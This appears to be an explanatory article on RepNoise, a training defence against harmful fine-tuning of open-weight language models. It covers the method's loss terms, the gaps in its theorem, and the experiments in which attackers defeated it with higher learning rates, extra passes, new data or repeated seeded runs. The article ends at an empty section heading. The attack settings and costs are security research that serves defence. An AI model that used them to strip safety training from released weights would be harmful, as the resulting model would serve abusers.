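# Representation Noising (RepNoise) as a defence against harmful fine-tuning, and how it held up in outside tests

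## Harmful fine-tuning and how RepNoise tries to block it

Representation Noising (RepNoise) is a method for training a large language model so that later training on harmful data should fail to make it harmful. Domenic Rosati of Dalhousie University and nine co-authors presented it in 2024 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They designed it for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and alter. A developer applies RepNoise once, before release, and cannot control what others do with the model afterwards. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) reported that a treated copy of Llama-2-7B-chat, a seven-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, stayed mostly harmless under attacks that turned the untreated model harmful. They also reported ways to break the defence, and other researchers soon found more.

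### Why refusal training fails on open weights

Developers make a chat model safe mostly by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tune it (train the finished model further on a smaller dataset) on examples of declined requests, then usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model using people's ratings of its answers. A company that offers the model through its own website can also filter requests, watch for misuse and restrict access. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that these outer protections stop working once the weights are public. The only remaining protection is what training has built into the weights.

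A few steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo a model's refusal training, and so can deleting a small number of neurons. Rosati and colleagues adopt an explanation from earlier studies of model internals, that safety behaviour depends on a small proportion of the weights and the harmful capability remains in the model. On this view, an attacker only has to remove the refusals and does not have to teach the model anything new.

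A harmful fine-tuning attack is therefore ordinary training with bad data. The attacker starts from the released weights $\theta$ of a model $M$, collects a dataset $D_{\text{harmful}}$ of prompts $X$ paired with compliant answers $Y$, and looks for the weights that minimise the language-modelling loss on it:

$$\theta[t^{\star}] = \arg\min_{\theta[t]} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_{\text{harmful}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_{\theta[t]}(X),\,Y)\big]$$

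$t$ counts training steps, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss for text, which rises as the model gives lower probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) of the target answer. Lowering this loss makes the harmful answers more likely. The attack succeeds if some measure of harmfulness $g(M_\theta)$ rises above a threshold $\phi$ that the defender has chosen. A firm that wants the model to learn its product catalogue runs the same procedure on different text, so it is hard to block the attack without also blocking legitimate fine-tuning.

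### Four conditions for a defence

The same group had already defined a successful defence in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024). They start from the attacker's training budget and call a model "immunized" if it meets four conditions.

Resistance can be strong or weak. A model has strong resistance if its harmfulness never exceeds $\phi$, however many steps the attacker takes. Weak resistance assumes the attacker will eventually succeed, so the defender tries to make the attack impractical by maximising the number of steps before $g$ crosses $\phi$. RepNoise aims for weak resistance. Both definitions depend on where the defender sets the threshold, and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* offers two options. The strict one is the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. The lax one only requires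 that the defended model be less harmful after an attack than an undefended model would be, and the paper does not count that as a real defence.

Stability means that the immunized model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks. Generalization means that the defence holds against harmful examples the defender never had. These may come from the same domain as the defender's own examples (other toxic text, say) or, in the harder case, from a different one. Trainability means that people can still fine-tune the model on harmless data about as quickly as before. This last condition is optional, because a model that nobody can train is still safe from this attack. The group wanted it anyway, because users with innocent purposes would otherwise have good reason to remove the defence and share the resulting model.

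The framework excludes attackers who can afford to train a capable model from scratch. It also covers only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning towards harmful ends or direct editing of the weights.

### BeaverTails and the harmfulness score

Nearly all the RepNoise experiments draw the harmful data for training and testing the defence from BeaverTails, a public collection of 333,963 question-answer pairs. Its makers took questions from an earlier set of adversarial prompts and had Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, answer them. Crowdworkers then marked each pair safe or unsafe and sorted the unsafe ones into 14 kinds of harm, such as violent crime or animal abuse. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, a November 2026 paper on a newer defence, still uses BeaverTails to measure resistance.

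RepNoise needs pairs of answers to the same question, one harmful and one harmless. Rosati and colleagues kept the unsafe questions with unsafe answers, had Llama-2-7B-chat answer the same questions, and used a classifier to check that the new answers were safe. This left 18,106 pairs. In one pair, the question is a request for tips on picking pockets. The harmful answer begins to list some, and the harmless one declines and talks about respecting other people's property.

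The same classifier supplies the harmfulness score. It is a small language model (DeBERTa-v3-xsmall) that the group trained on about 330,000 BeaverTails pairs to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. It rates each answer from 0 to 1, and a model's score is the average over a set of test questions, 300 in the main experiment. The original Llama-2-7B-chat scores 0.05, and about 0.73 after a strong attack. Because the score averages the classifier's confidence, a score of 0.12 does not mean that 12 per cent of the answers are harmful.

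The classifier reaches an F1 of 0.87 on BeaverTails. F1 combines false alarms and misses, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The classifier's scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with those of a version of GPT-4 used as a judge, but only 0.42 with Google's Perspective API and 0.17 with OpenAI's moderation service. The group takes the two lower figures as a sign that general moderation tools handle harmful question-answering badly. The classifier's score is probably adequate for telling a refusing model from a compliant one.

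### The training procedure

RepNoise changes a model's representations, which are the internal activations it computes for a text at each layer. Llama-2-7B-chat has 32 layers, and each transforms the output of the one before. RepNoise aims to damage the representations of harmful answers throughout the network, so that the model has no intact harmful capability for fine-tuning to reactivate.

Each training step draws a batch of harmless examples and the matching batch of harmful ones. The two halves of a pair share the question, and the question itself is not what the defender wants to destroy, since the model must still understand it in order to refuse. RepNoise therefore computes a mask over the tokens the two texts have in common and leaves those tokens out of the two destructive terms described below. (The pseudocode, read literally, multiplies the harmful text by the shared tokens, which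 would keep the question and discard the answer. The accompanying explanation makes clear that the group intends the opposite.)

The first of the three loss terms, $\ell_{\text{stability}}$, is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the harmless half of the pairs, which the optimiser minimises as usual. In the BeaverTails recipe, this half consists of refusals and other safe answers, so the term trains the model to respond safely to harmful questions.

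The second term is gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the harmful answers to make them less likely. Applying it only at the output tends to change mainly the last layers, and Rosati and colleagues wanted a deeper effect. They take the activations from each layer's feed-forward block, before the model adds them back to its running total, and apply the model's final prediction step to them as if that layer were the last. This gives a loss $\ell_{\text{ascent}}^{\,l}$ for each layer $l$, which they average over all $L$ layers.

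A loss that the optimiser maximises can grow without limit and would outweigh the other terms if left alone, so the procedure uses the logarithm of the average loss. The gradient of $\log \ell$ is the gradient of $\ell$ divided by $\ell$, so the upward push weakens as the loss grows. RepNoise borrows from an earlier method, described in *Non-Transferable Learning* (2021), that handles the same problem with a hard cap. To protect commercial models, Wang, Xu and colleagues trained image classifiers to work on one kind of data and fail on another, and they capped the loss on the second kind at a fixed bound.

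Wang and colleagues also saw that ascent might not be enough, because it can spoil the final classifier while leaving the underlying features unchanged. A few labelled examples then restore performance. Rosati and colleagues make the corresponding argument for language models. Their remedy is the third term, which gives the method its name. It pushes the representations of harmful answers towards Gaussian noise, meaning random vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,\mathbf{I})$.

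On paper the noise term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between the distribution of harmful representations and $\mathcal{N}(0,\mathbf{I})$. Computing it requires knowing the first distribution, and all a training run has is a batch of samples from it. The implementation therefore uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ through samples alone. With a Gaussian kernel, as Wang and colleagues write it,

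$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim P}\big[e^{-\|z-z'\|^2}\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P,\,z'\sim Q}\big[e^{-\|z-z'\|^2}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim Q}\big[e^{-\|z-z'\|^2}\big]$$

The exponential is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. The result is zero when the distributions coincide, and gradient descent can reduce it because it is differentiable. RepNoise uses a multi-kernel version, which combines several such kernels. It uses MMD to pull harmful representations and noise together, whereas Wang and colleagues used it to drive two kinds of data apart.

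Replacing the KL term with MMD weakens the constraint. The KL term in the derivation concerns the distribution of representations *given* a particular input. If that distribution is pure noise for every input, the representation carries no information about which input produced it. The algorithm instead uses MMD to compare noise with the activations of a whole batch. A batch can look Gaussian in aggregate while each vector still identifies its text, for example when each text maps to its own randomly drawn vector.

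Put together, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} \;-\; \alpha \,\log\!\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\ell_{\text{ascent}}^{\,l}\Big) \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\ell_{\text{noise}}^{\,l}$$

with $\alpha$ weighting the ascent and $\beta$ the noise. For the main BeaverTails model the group set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, after a grid search, and trained for one pass over 10,000 pairs.

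Those two numbers are hard to interpret because *Representation Noising* is inconsistent about which term each letter weights. The formula above follows the paper's Algorithm 1, and Qi and colleagues assign the letters the same way. Equation 5 of the paper swaps them, with $\alpha$ on the noise and $\beta$ on the ascent. The text around that equation introduces the letters in the order of Algorithm 1, which suggests a slip in the equation. But an appendix on probing experiments describes the move from $\beta = 4$ to $\beta = 0.001$ as putting less weight on raising the harmful loss, which only makes sense under equation 5. So in the published model, either the ascent has a thousand times the weight of the noise or the reverse. The released checkpoint (the saved weights that outsiders later tested) is named "repnoise_0.001_beta", which fits both readings. The line of training code that adds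 up the three terms would show which weighting was used.

### Theorem 1

Rosati and colleagues also argue theoretically that this kind of training should make harmful fine-tuning harder. Their argument uses the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ between the input text $X$ and its representation $Z$, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other and is zero when the two are independent. According to their Theorem 1, an attacker is least likely to reach a harmful model when starting from the weights that minimise $I(X;Z)$ on harmful data.

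"Least likely to reach" has a precise source. Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, treated training as the motion of a particle that rolls downhill on the loss surface while random kicks disturb it, and derived the probability of its getting from weights $w_0$ to weights $w_f$ in a given time:

$$p(w_f,t_f\mid w_0,t_0) = e^{-\frac{1}{2D}[U(w_f)-U(w_0)]}\int_{w_0}^{w_f} e^{-\frac{1}{2D}\int_{t_0}^{t_f}\left[\frac{1}{2}\dot{w}^2 + \frac{1}{2}\|\nabla U\|^2 - D\,\nabla^2 U\right]dt}\,dw(t)$$

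$U$ is the loss, $\dot{w}$ the speed of the particle, and $D$ the strength of the kicks, which grows with the learning rate (the size of each update) and shrinks with the batch size. The factor in front, the static potential, depends only on the two endpoints. The integral, called reachability, adds up all the paths between them. *Representation Noising* works with a simplified version:

$$p \approx e^{-[\mathcal{L}(\theta^{\star})-\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)]}\int_{\theta_0}^{\theta^{\star}} e^{-\int_{0}^{t^{\star}}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\,dt}\,d\theta(t)$$

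This drops the random fluctuations along with $D$. It also sets the divergence term $\nabla^2 U$, which describes the curvature of the loss surface, to zero and replaces the speed and the squared gradient with the gradient alone. The group calls setting the divergence to zero a strong assumption and concedes that the term might matter a great deal. Including it would require second derivatives of the loss, and they left that to future work.

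In the proof, the defender controls only the starting point $\theta_0$. The group argues that a higher loss there widens the static gap and enlarges the gradients along the way, and that each of these makes the transition less probable. A theorem of Wang and colleagues links a higher prediction loss to lower mutual information $I(Z;Y)$ between the representation and the correct output. The last step is the data processing inequality, $I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$. The output depends on the input only through the representation, so it cannot contain more information about the input than the representation does. Reducing $I(X;Z)$ therefore lowers the upper limit on $I(X;Y)$, which is why RepNoise includes a noise term.

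The argument is weak, starting with the static factor. Its exponent is the starting loss minus the final loss, so a defender who raises the starting loss makes the factor larger and the transition *more* probable. In the physical picture, a ball placed higher on the hill has further to fall. The proof instead treats the wider gap as an obstacle.

The simplified formula penalises paths with large gradients. But the expression from which Achille and colleagues start penalises a path only for departing from the direction and speed set by the gradient, so a path that follows the gradient incurs no penalty. Their full formula is consistent with this. Along such a path, the integral of $\|\nabla U\|^2$ equals the total drop in loss, so the reachability factor loses exactly what the static factor gains. Only the curvature term remains, and *Representation Noising* sets it to zero. The simplified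 theory therefore omits the one term that doesn't cancel along the route an attacker's optimiser would naturally take.

The information-theoretic half has gaps too. Wang and colleagues proved their result for classification with equally many examples of each class, but the next words in a text are far from balanced. Their theorem also shows that higher loss implies lower information, whereas Theorem 1 needs the converse, which its proof assumes. It is also doubtful that $I(X;Z)$ can fall at all. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models map different input texts to different representations, and that training preserves this. If a representation identifies its input exactly, $I(X;Z)$ equals the full information content of the input whatever the weights are, so training cannot reduce it. A defender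 could still make the information hard to *use*, which may be what RepNoise does in practice, but the theorem is about a different quantity.

Even if all of this were repaired, the theorem would not tell a defender how many steps an attacker needs. It ranks starting points by a probability but attaches no number to the best of them, or to the weights that a real training run finds. With $D$ gone, the attacker's learning rate and batch size no longer appear in the formula, although the group uses learning rate as one of its two measures of attack strength. Achille and colleagues do derive an expected convergence time, which grows exponentially with the difference in complexity between the two tasks. However, it is an average, not a lower bound, it contains constants they had to fit to data, and they tested it on image classifiers. *Representation Noising* does not include it. Weak resistance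 is a claim about a number of steps, and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* had recommended methods with provable bounds on what it takes to undo them, but RepNoise has no such bound.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) offers more tractable theory for a much simpler setting than full fine-tuning of Llama-2. Its attacker trains only a linear classifier on top of linear features. In this setting, how fast gradient descent converges depends on the condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that a matrix stretches a vector. A defender who increases this number for harmful data slows the attack by an amount that can be calculated.

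In the slides for their NeurIPS talk, Rosati and colleagues list among RepNoise's limitations that it does not optimally minimise the transition probability, that understanding of training dynamics is still very limited, and that the method "requires empirical validation".

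## What the authors' own experiments showed

### The main test

*Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), the long version of the RepNoise paper, reports the full set of experiments. In the main test, the group fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, with and without RepNoise, on harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails and measured how harmful the model became. Each attack made one pass over the data, using 1,000 or 10,000 examples and a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, $6\times10^{-5}$ or $8\times10^{-5}$. At lower learning rates, even the undefended model stayed mostly harmless, and at $5\times10^{-4}$, attacks often left it unable to write fluent text.

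The group trained RepNoise on the same samples that the attack then used. They call this the best case for the defender, who in practice would not know what data an attacker will choose. The test questions were new to the model.

| Attack (learning rate, examples) | No defence | Extra safety training | Gradient ascent | Adversarial loss | Security Vectors | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
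| Before attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| $6\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| $6\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
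| $8\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

At the strongest setting, the undefended model scored 0.73 and the RepNoise model 0.12. The paper counts any score below the undefended model's as a success, which is the laxer of the two thresholds in the group's earlier framework. The stricter threshold was the model's score before the attack, 0.05. The RepNoise model did not meet it, but 0.12 is so much closer to 0.05 than to 0.73 that it would be unreasonable to hold this against the method.

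None of the alternatives that would work on released weights came close to RepNoise. Extra safety training, in which the group fine-tuned the model on refusals to 10,000 harmful questions, did worse than no defence against the weakest attack. Gradient ascent on harmful answers made the model more harmful before any attack, and failed against attacks with 10,000 examples at every learning rate. The "adversarial loss" adds a stability term to gradient ascent, which fixed the increase in harmfulness before the attack but did little to improve resistance.

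Security Vectors did better, but it requires the defender to control the fine-tuning, so it is not really an alternative to RepNoise. The defender first trains a small set of add-on weights on harmful data, then keeps them frozen and switched on while the rest of the model trains. The loss on harmful data is already low, so the model has little left to learn from it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the add-on out.

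The group also attacked a copy of the model with random weights, to see how fast harmful behaviour appears from scratch. After 10,000 examples, its harmfulness score was between 0.82 and 0.86, higher than that of any attacked Llama model. Random weights hold no information about crime or weapons, so the model must have reached that score by imitating the phrasing of the examples. The score evidently responds to text that looks like a harmful answer, whether or not the answer would help anyone. The group concluded that the model with random weights was not a useful control.

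In a second test, the group trained models to continue toxic passages, using 351 examples and four passes, and scored the output with Google's Perspective API. The undefended model's toxicity rose from 0.24 to between 0.40 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's stayed at or below 0.07. The group used different RepNoise settings for this test ($\alpha=2$, $\beta=4$, four passes) from those that worked for harmful questions.

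### Capability, harmless training and unseen kinds of harm

RepNoise did little harm to the model's scores on standard benchmarks. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 0.46 to 0.45, and the largest drop on any of the seven benchmarks was 0.02. The model did become more cautious on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request for the definition of a bomb. Llama-2-7B-chat fully answered 88 per cent of these prompts before RepNoise and 71 per cent after. Most of the difference came from partial refusals, which rose from 4 to 17 per cent. Rosati and colleagues describe the increase in refusals as small but significant, though a user might not find it small.

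The treated model could still learn harmless tasks. The group fine-tuned the treated and untreated models on five datasets that involve turning text into structured data, such as extracting a game's name, platforms and release year from a description. They used the same learning rate as in their strongest attack, $8\times10^{-5}$. On all five datasets, the two models ended within 0.01 of each other on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the correct output. This is good evidence that RepNoise had not simply made the weights untrainable. One of the datasets, ViGGO, has about 5,100 training examples, fewer than the larger attacks used.

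The group then attacked these retrained models with 1,000 harmful examples at the lowest learning rate. Four of the five RepNoise versions scored 0.08 or less. The fifth, trained on CACAPO, a dataset of Dutch and English news, scored 0.27. The group noted that further harmless training might undo the defence.

To test generalization, Rosati and colleagues left one category of BeaverTails, such as violence or privacy, out of the defence's training data and then attacked with 1,000 examples from that category. Across the five categories they tested, the RepNoise models scored at most 0.14, while the undefended models scored between 0.40 and 0.81. In a further test, they trained RepNoise on 5,000 random examples and attacked with 5,000 others, and the scores stayed between 0.08 and 0.12. The main result therefore did not depend on the defender having the attacker's exact examples. However, all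 the examples came from BeaverTails, whose questions come from one source and answers from one model. In their abstract for the NeurIPS poster, Rosati and colleagues accordingly limit the generalization claim to harmful data from the same distribution.

### Low scores from broken models

The group repeated the main test on Llama-2-13B-chat and four models from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 series. After the attacks, the undefended models scored between 0.50 and 0.79, while the RepNoise versions scored between 0.00 and 0.12. These results are nominally better than those for the 7B model.

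Many of the lowest scores have another explanation. When the group read the answers, they found that some defended models had stopped producing sensible text. Before the attack, the defended 4B Qwen model refused to help steal corn from the roadside. After 500 steps of the attack, it answered that corn "is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". The classifier detects nothing harmful in this answer, so it gives a low score. The 13B Llama model's example answer stayed fluent and still discouraged theft.

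The group also marked the RepNoise version of Llama-2-7B-chat as disfluent at two learning rates in a wider sweep, $4\times10^{-5}$ and $7\times10^{-5}$. It scored 0.00 at both rates, which lie between ones in the main test. The undefended model remained fluent at both and scored 0.72 and 0.77.

A model that collapses into incoherent text is of no use to an attacker, so collapse may be acceptable to someone who only wants to prevent harm. But the harmfulness score does not show whether a model still refuses or has collapsed. If a defended model also collapses under ordinary fine-tuning, it fails the trainability condition, and the group reports trainability only for Llama-2-7B-chat.

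### Attacks that succeeded

The same paper describes several attacks that succeeded against RepNoise. With 10,000 examples and a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, the defended model scored 0.74, as high as an undefended one. That learning rate is less than four times the highest in the main test. The group says it left this rate out of the main results to show settings at which other defences had some success.

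Extending the headline attack to a second pass over the 10,000 examples also defeated RepNoise at learning rates of $8\times10^{-5}$ and above. The group estimated that one pass took 26 minutes and cost at most 1.40 Canadian dollars in rented hardware, which is a low cost to impose on attackers, even for a defence that aims only at weak resistance.

Changing the data did more damage than the longer attacks. HEx-PHI is a set of 330 harmful questions that resemble those in BeaverTails but differ in source, formatting and some categories, such as malware. It has no answers, so the group generated unsafe ones with a Llama model they had already attacked and checked them by hand. They then attacked a BeaverTails-trained RepNoise model with 100 of these examples, and it scored 0.74, compared with 0.06 after the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples.

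The attack made 25 passes in batches of 64, or about 50 weight updates, whereas one pass over 10,000 examples in batches of eight takes 1,250. RepNoise therefore withstood over a thousand updates on familiar data but failed within about 50 on slightly unfamiliar data. When the group extended the defence with the other 230 HEx-PHI questions, the score fell to 0.01. The method could therefore cover the new data once the defender had some of it, which helps only if the defender can guess where the attacker's data will come from.

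The defence did not transfer reliably between more distant kinds of text. A model defended with BeaverTails and attacked with toxic passages reached 0.63 at the lowest learning rate, compared with 0.40 for an undefended model. Defending with toxic passages gave some protection against an attack with BeaverTails. The defended model reached 0.05 at the lowest learning rate, compared with 0.47 for an undefended model, but the gap narrowed at the highest learning rate, where they reached 0.64 and 0.74.

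RepNoise also depends on the model's existing safety training. It lowered the harmfulness score of plain Llama-2-7B, which has no such training, from 0.58 to 0.08, but an attack with 1,000 examples at a learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$ raised the score to 0.73.

Rosati and colleagues put the warning "RepNoise Can be Broken!" on the main results slide of their NeurIPS presentation, and noted on a later slide that much stronger attacks are possible.

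### Sensitivity to settings and seeds

Small changes to RepNoise's own training could also ruin it. The scores below are for Llama-2-7B-chat after the strongest attack of the main test.

| RepNoise training | Score after attack |
|---|---|
| Main settings (learning rate $2\times10^{-5}$, one pass, $\beta=0.001$, seed 42) | 0.12 |
| Learning rate $4\times10^{-5}$ | 0.74 |
| Two passes | 0.78 |
| $\beta=0.01$ | 0.38 |
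| $\beta=0.0001$ | 0.75 |
| $\beta=4$ | 0.65 |
| Seed 7 | 0.75 |
| Seed 17 | 0.77 |

Doubling the learning rate or training for twice as long removed the protection entirely. There is no obvious rule for finding good values. The best learning rate the group found for the 13B Llama model was $1\times10^{-3}$, fifty times the value for the 7B model.

For the main model, the authors searched over five values of $\alpha$, six of $\beta$, seven learning rates and three training lengths, or 630 combinations if they tried them all. They report the search results as scores against the strongest attack in the main test. So 0.12 appears to be the best configuration's score on the same attack used to help select it, which tends to make a method look better than it is. The tests on withheld categories partly address this concern because they used other attack data.

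RepNoise's success against the stronger attacks depended on the random seed, which fixes chance elements such as the order of the training examples and should not matter much to a sound defence. In the seed study, the strongest attack produced scores of 0.11 with seed 42, 0.75 with seed 7 and 0.77 with seed 17. With seed 17, the defence also failed against 1,000 examples at $8\times10^{-5}$, with a score of 0.79. At $6\times10^{-5}$ and 1,000 examples, it held with all three seeds, with scores of 0.12 or below.

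Rosati and colleagues report conflicting results for seed 17. In their appendix on stronger attacks, they describe it as unusually robust, withstanding three passes at $8\times10^{-5}$ and every learning rate short of those that ruin the model's text. In the seed study in another appendix, it fails after one pass at the same learning rate. Seed 7 fails at $8\times10^{-5}$ in both appendices. The group may have mixed up two runs or changed something between them, but the paper gives no way to tell.

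A "not" seems to be missing from the first of these appendices, where the group writes that "the random seeds were cherry-picked". The rest of the sentence explains that they used the standard seed of 42 throughout. Elsewhere they state that they picked 42 at random and did not optimise for it. That may be true, but they presumably tuned the other settings with this seed, since it was the default for all their experiments.

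Because of this sensitivity, the group did not report averages over seeds. The three scores for the strongest attack average 0.54. The main table claims statistical significance ($p<0.001$), but the test probably compared answers from single runs. If so, it shows that this RepNoise model was less harmful than the others, but not whether another model trained the same way would be. A defender could search for a seed that works well before release, but cannot control the seed an attacker uses.

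### Whether RepNoise removes harmful information

The group attributes the good results to what they call "depth", the removal of harmful information from every layer.

The group tested the loss terms most directly in an ablation that removed one at a time. The table labels the rows "w/ noise" and "w/ ascent", but the accompanying text shows that each label names the term that was removed. Without gradient ascent, the model scored 0.77 even under the weakest attack. Without the noise term, it scored 0.08 under the weakest attack, 0.32 with 1,000 examples at $8\times10^{-5}$, and 0.71 with 10,000. The group concludes that both terms are necessary. The evidence is strong for ascent but much weaker for noise, because the complete method scored 0.75 and 0.77 under the strongest attack with the other two seeds, so a single run at 0.71 could be bad luck.

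Layer freezing gave clearer results. The group applied RepNoise with some layers frozen, then attacked the model with 1,000 examples at a learning rate of $6\times10^{-5}$, a setting at which the full defence had held for all three seeds. With layers 20 to 31 frozen, the harmfulness score was 0.10, the same as for the full method. It rose to 0.56 with layers 10 to 20 frozen and to 0.72 with layers 0 to 10 frozen, the latter about the same as with no defence. Both increases are far larger than the differences between seeds at that setting.

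RepNoise therefore has to change the early layers to work, but the experiment doesn't show that it removes harmful information from them. The result would be the same if RepNoise's changes to those layers only made the model harder to train and left all the harmful information in place. The frozen runs also apparently kept settings that the group had tuned for training every layer, and RepNoise is sensitive to changes in its training.

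The group next measured how probable each layer makes harmful text by applying the model's final prediction step to the activations at every layer, for 100 harmful and 100 harmless samples. The adversarial loss lowered the probability of harmful text mostly in the last layers, while RepNoise lowered it fairly evenly throughout. But RepNoise's layer-by-layer ascent term trains the model to do almost exactly this. The measurement therefore confirms that the training achieved its objective, but it is not independent evidence that the information is gone.

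Linear probes test more directly whether RepNoise erases the distinction between harmful and harmless content. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations. The researchers fed 15,000 BeaverTails question-answer pairs to each model, averaged the activations at each layer, and trained a probe to tell harmful pairs from harmless ones. If RepNoise had erased the distinction, the probe should do badly. The probe was significantly less accurate on the RepNoise model in the main text than on the original model or on one defended with the adversarial loss ($p<5\times10^{-12}$).

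However, that RepNoise model was an earlier one with $\beta=4$, a setting that resisted poorly and scored 0.65 under the strongest attack. The group repeated the probes at $\beta=0.001$, the setting used for the headline results, and reported the outcome in an appendix. Average probe accuracy across the layers was only 0.003 lower than for the original model, a difference that was not significant by the usual standard ($p=0.065$).

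This is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The setting that measurably reduced the information gave poor protection, while the one that protected well left the information almost unchanged. The paper is inconsistent about which loss term $\beta$ weights, but that doesn't affect this comparison. There are only two settings, and the earlier model may have differed in other ways, but the probe results don't support the claim that RepNoise works by removing information.

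The probe results do not refute the claim either. A probe tests whether a model's activations distinguish harmful text from harmless text, and a model that refuses harmful requests needs to make some such distinction. RepNoise could in principle destroy the ability to write harmful answers and leave the ability to recognise them intact. The HEx-PHI result counts against this weaker version of the claim. About 50 updates on 100 examples raised the harmfulness score back to 0.74, which seems unlikely if the model had lost the ability to write harmful answers. One would expect this result if the ability had survived and RepNoise had only stopped fine-tuning on data like BeaverTails from restoring it.

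Rosati and colleagues suggest something similar. After an attack on the $\beta=0.001$ model, probe accuracy fell slightly instead of rising, and they speculate that RepNoise may have moved the weights to "an advantageous position in the loss landscape". If so, the harmful answers are still in the model, but ordinary training has trouble reaching them. Some of the same researchers later generalised this idea in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which treats resistance to harmful training as a matter of slowing the optimiser down.

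*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still repeats the original explanation. It cites the layer-freezing and probe experiments as signs that removing harmful information has to begin in the lower layers. It lists RepNoise's sensitivity to settings and its trouble with unfamiliar data among the method's limits, but its account of the mechanism leaves out the probes at $\beta=0.001$.

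## The re-evaluation by Princeton and Google researchers

In December 2024, a team from Princeton University and Google published an outside test of RepNoise, and presented it at ICLR, another major machine-learning conference, in 2025. Qi and colleagues mainly wanted to show how hard it is to evaluate any defence for open-weight models. They chose RepNoise as a case study because its authors had defined a threat model (a statement of what the attacker can do) and had said openly when the defence fails. One of the team, Nicholas Carlini of Google, had been breaking defences against adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that fool a classifier) since at least 2017. Many published defences against such inputs have turned out not to work.

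Qi and colleagues checked with the RepNoise authors that their re-implementation was correct, and thank Rosati for his comments on the manuscript.

### Shuffled data and five seeds

Qi and colleagues judged RepNoise by what a determined attacker could achieve within the limits Rosati and colleagues had set. They compare this to rating a safe. A TL-15 safe must withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. RepNoise's threat model allows the attacker to fine-tune the released weights but not to edit them in other ways, such as deleting neurons. Rosati and colleagues had also limited their main tests to three learning rates, though this limit was not part of the threat model. They had reported that higher rates break the defence. Qi and colleagues used the same three rates when they attacked with harmful data.

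In their first test, Qi's team used the released checkpoint and the original code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier. They changed the procedure only by shuffling the training examples and running each attack five times with different random seeds. The original attack code fed the examples to the model in a fixed order, and the model answered the test questions by always choosing the most probable next token (greedy decoding). Nothing in that procedure was random, so repeating an attack gave the same score.

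The researchers reproduced the published scores with shuffling off, and those scores still fell within the range of their five runs with shuffling on. But at learning rates of $6\times10^{-5}$ and $8\times10^{-5}$, the most harmful of the five RepNoise models scored almost the same as the undefended model after the same attack. The team reported these scores in a plot, not a table.

A defence that usually works gives little protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If a single run of an attack had a hypothetical 0.3 probability of success, at least one of five independent runs would succeed with probability $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$. The attacker could find the successful run by asking each resulting model a few harmful questions. Based on the RepNoise paper's estimates for one run, five runs would take a little over two hours and cost at most 7 Canadian dollars.

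Five runs were enough to expose RepNoise's weakness, but they would have been too few to show that it was secure. By the same arithmetic, an attack that succeeds 45 per cent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of failing all five.

This sensitivity differs from the one in the original paper's seed study, where two of three seeds left the model open to the strongest attack. That study probably varied the seed used to train the defence, since the attack code had no randomness for a seed to change. A defender can train with several seeds and release the best model. Qi and colleagues kept the released model fixed and varied only the attack, which the defender cannot control.

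The researchers got similar results with Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a rival defence meant to remove knowledge about biological weapons. They ran each of three published attacks five times, and the most successful run of each raised accuracy on a test of this knowledge from about 25 per cent, the level of guessing, to over 60 per cent. Fine-tuning on text that TAR was supposed to leave unaffected also restored much of that accuracy.

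### A standard trainer

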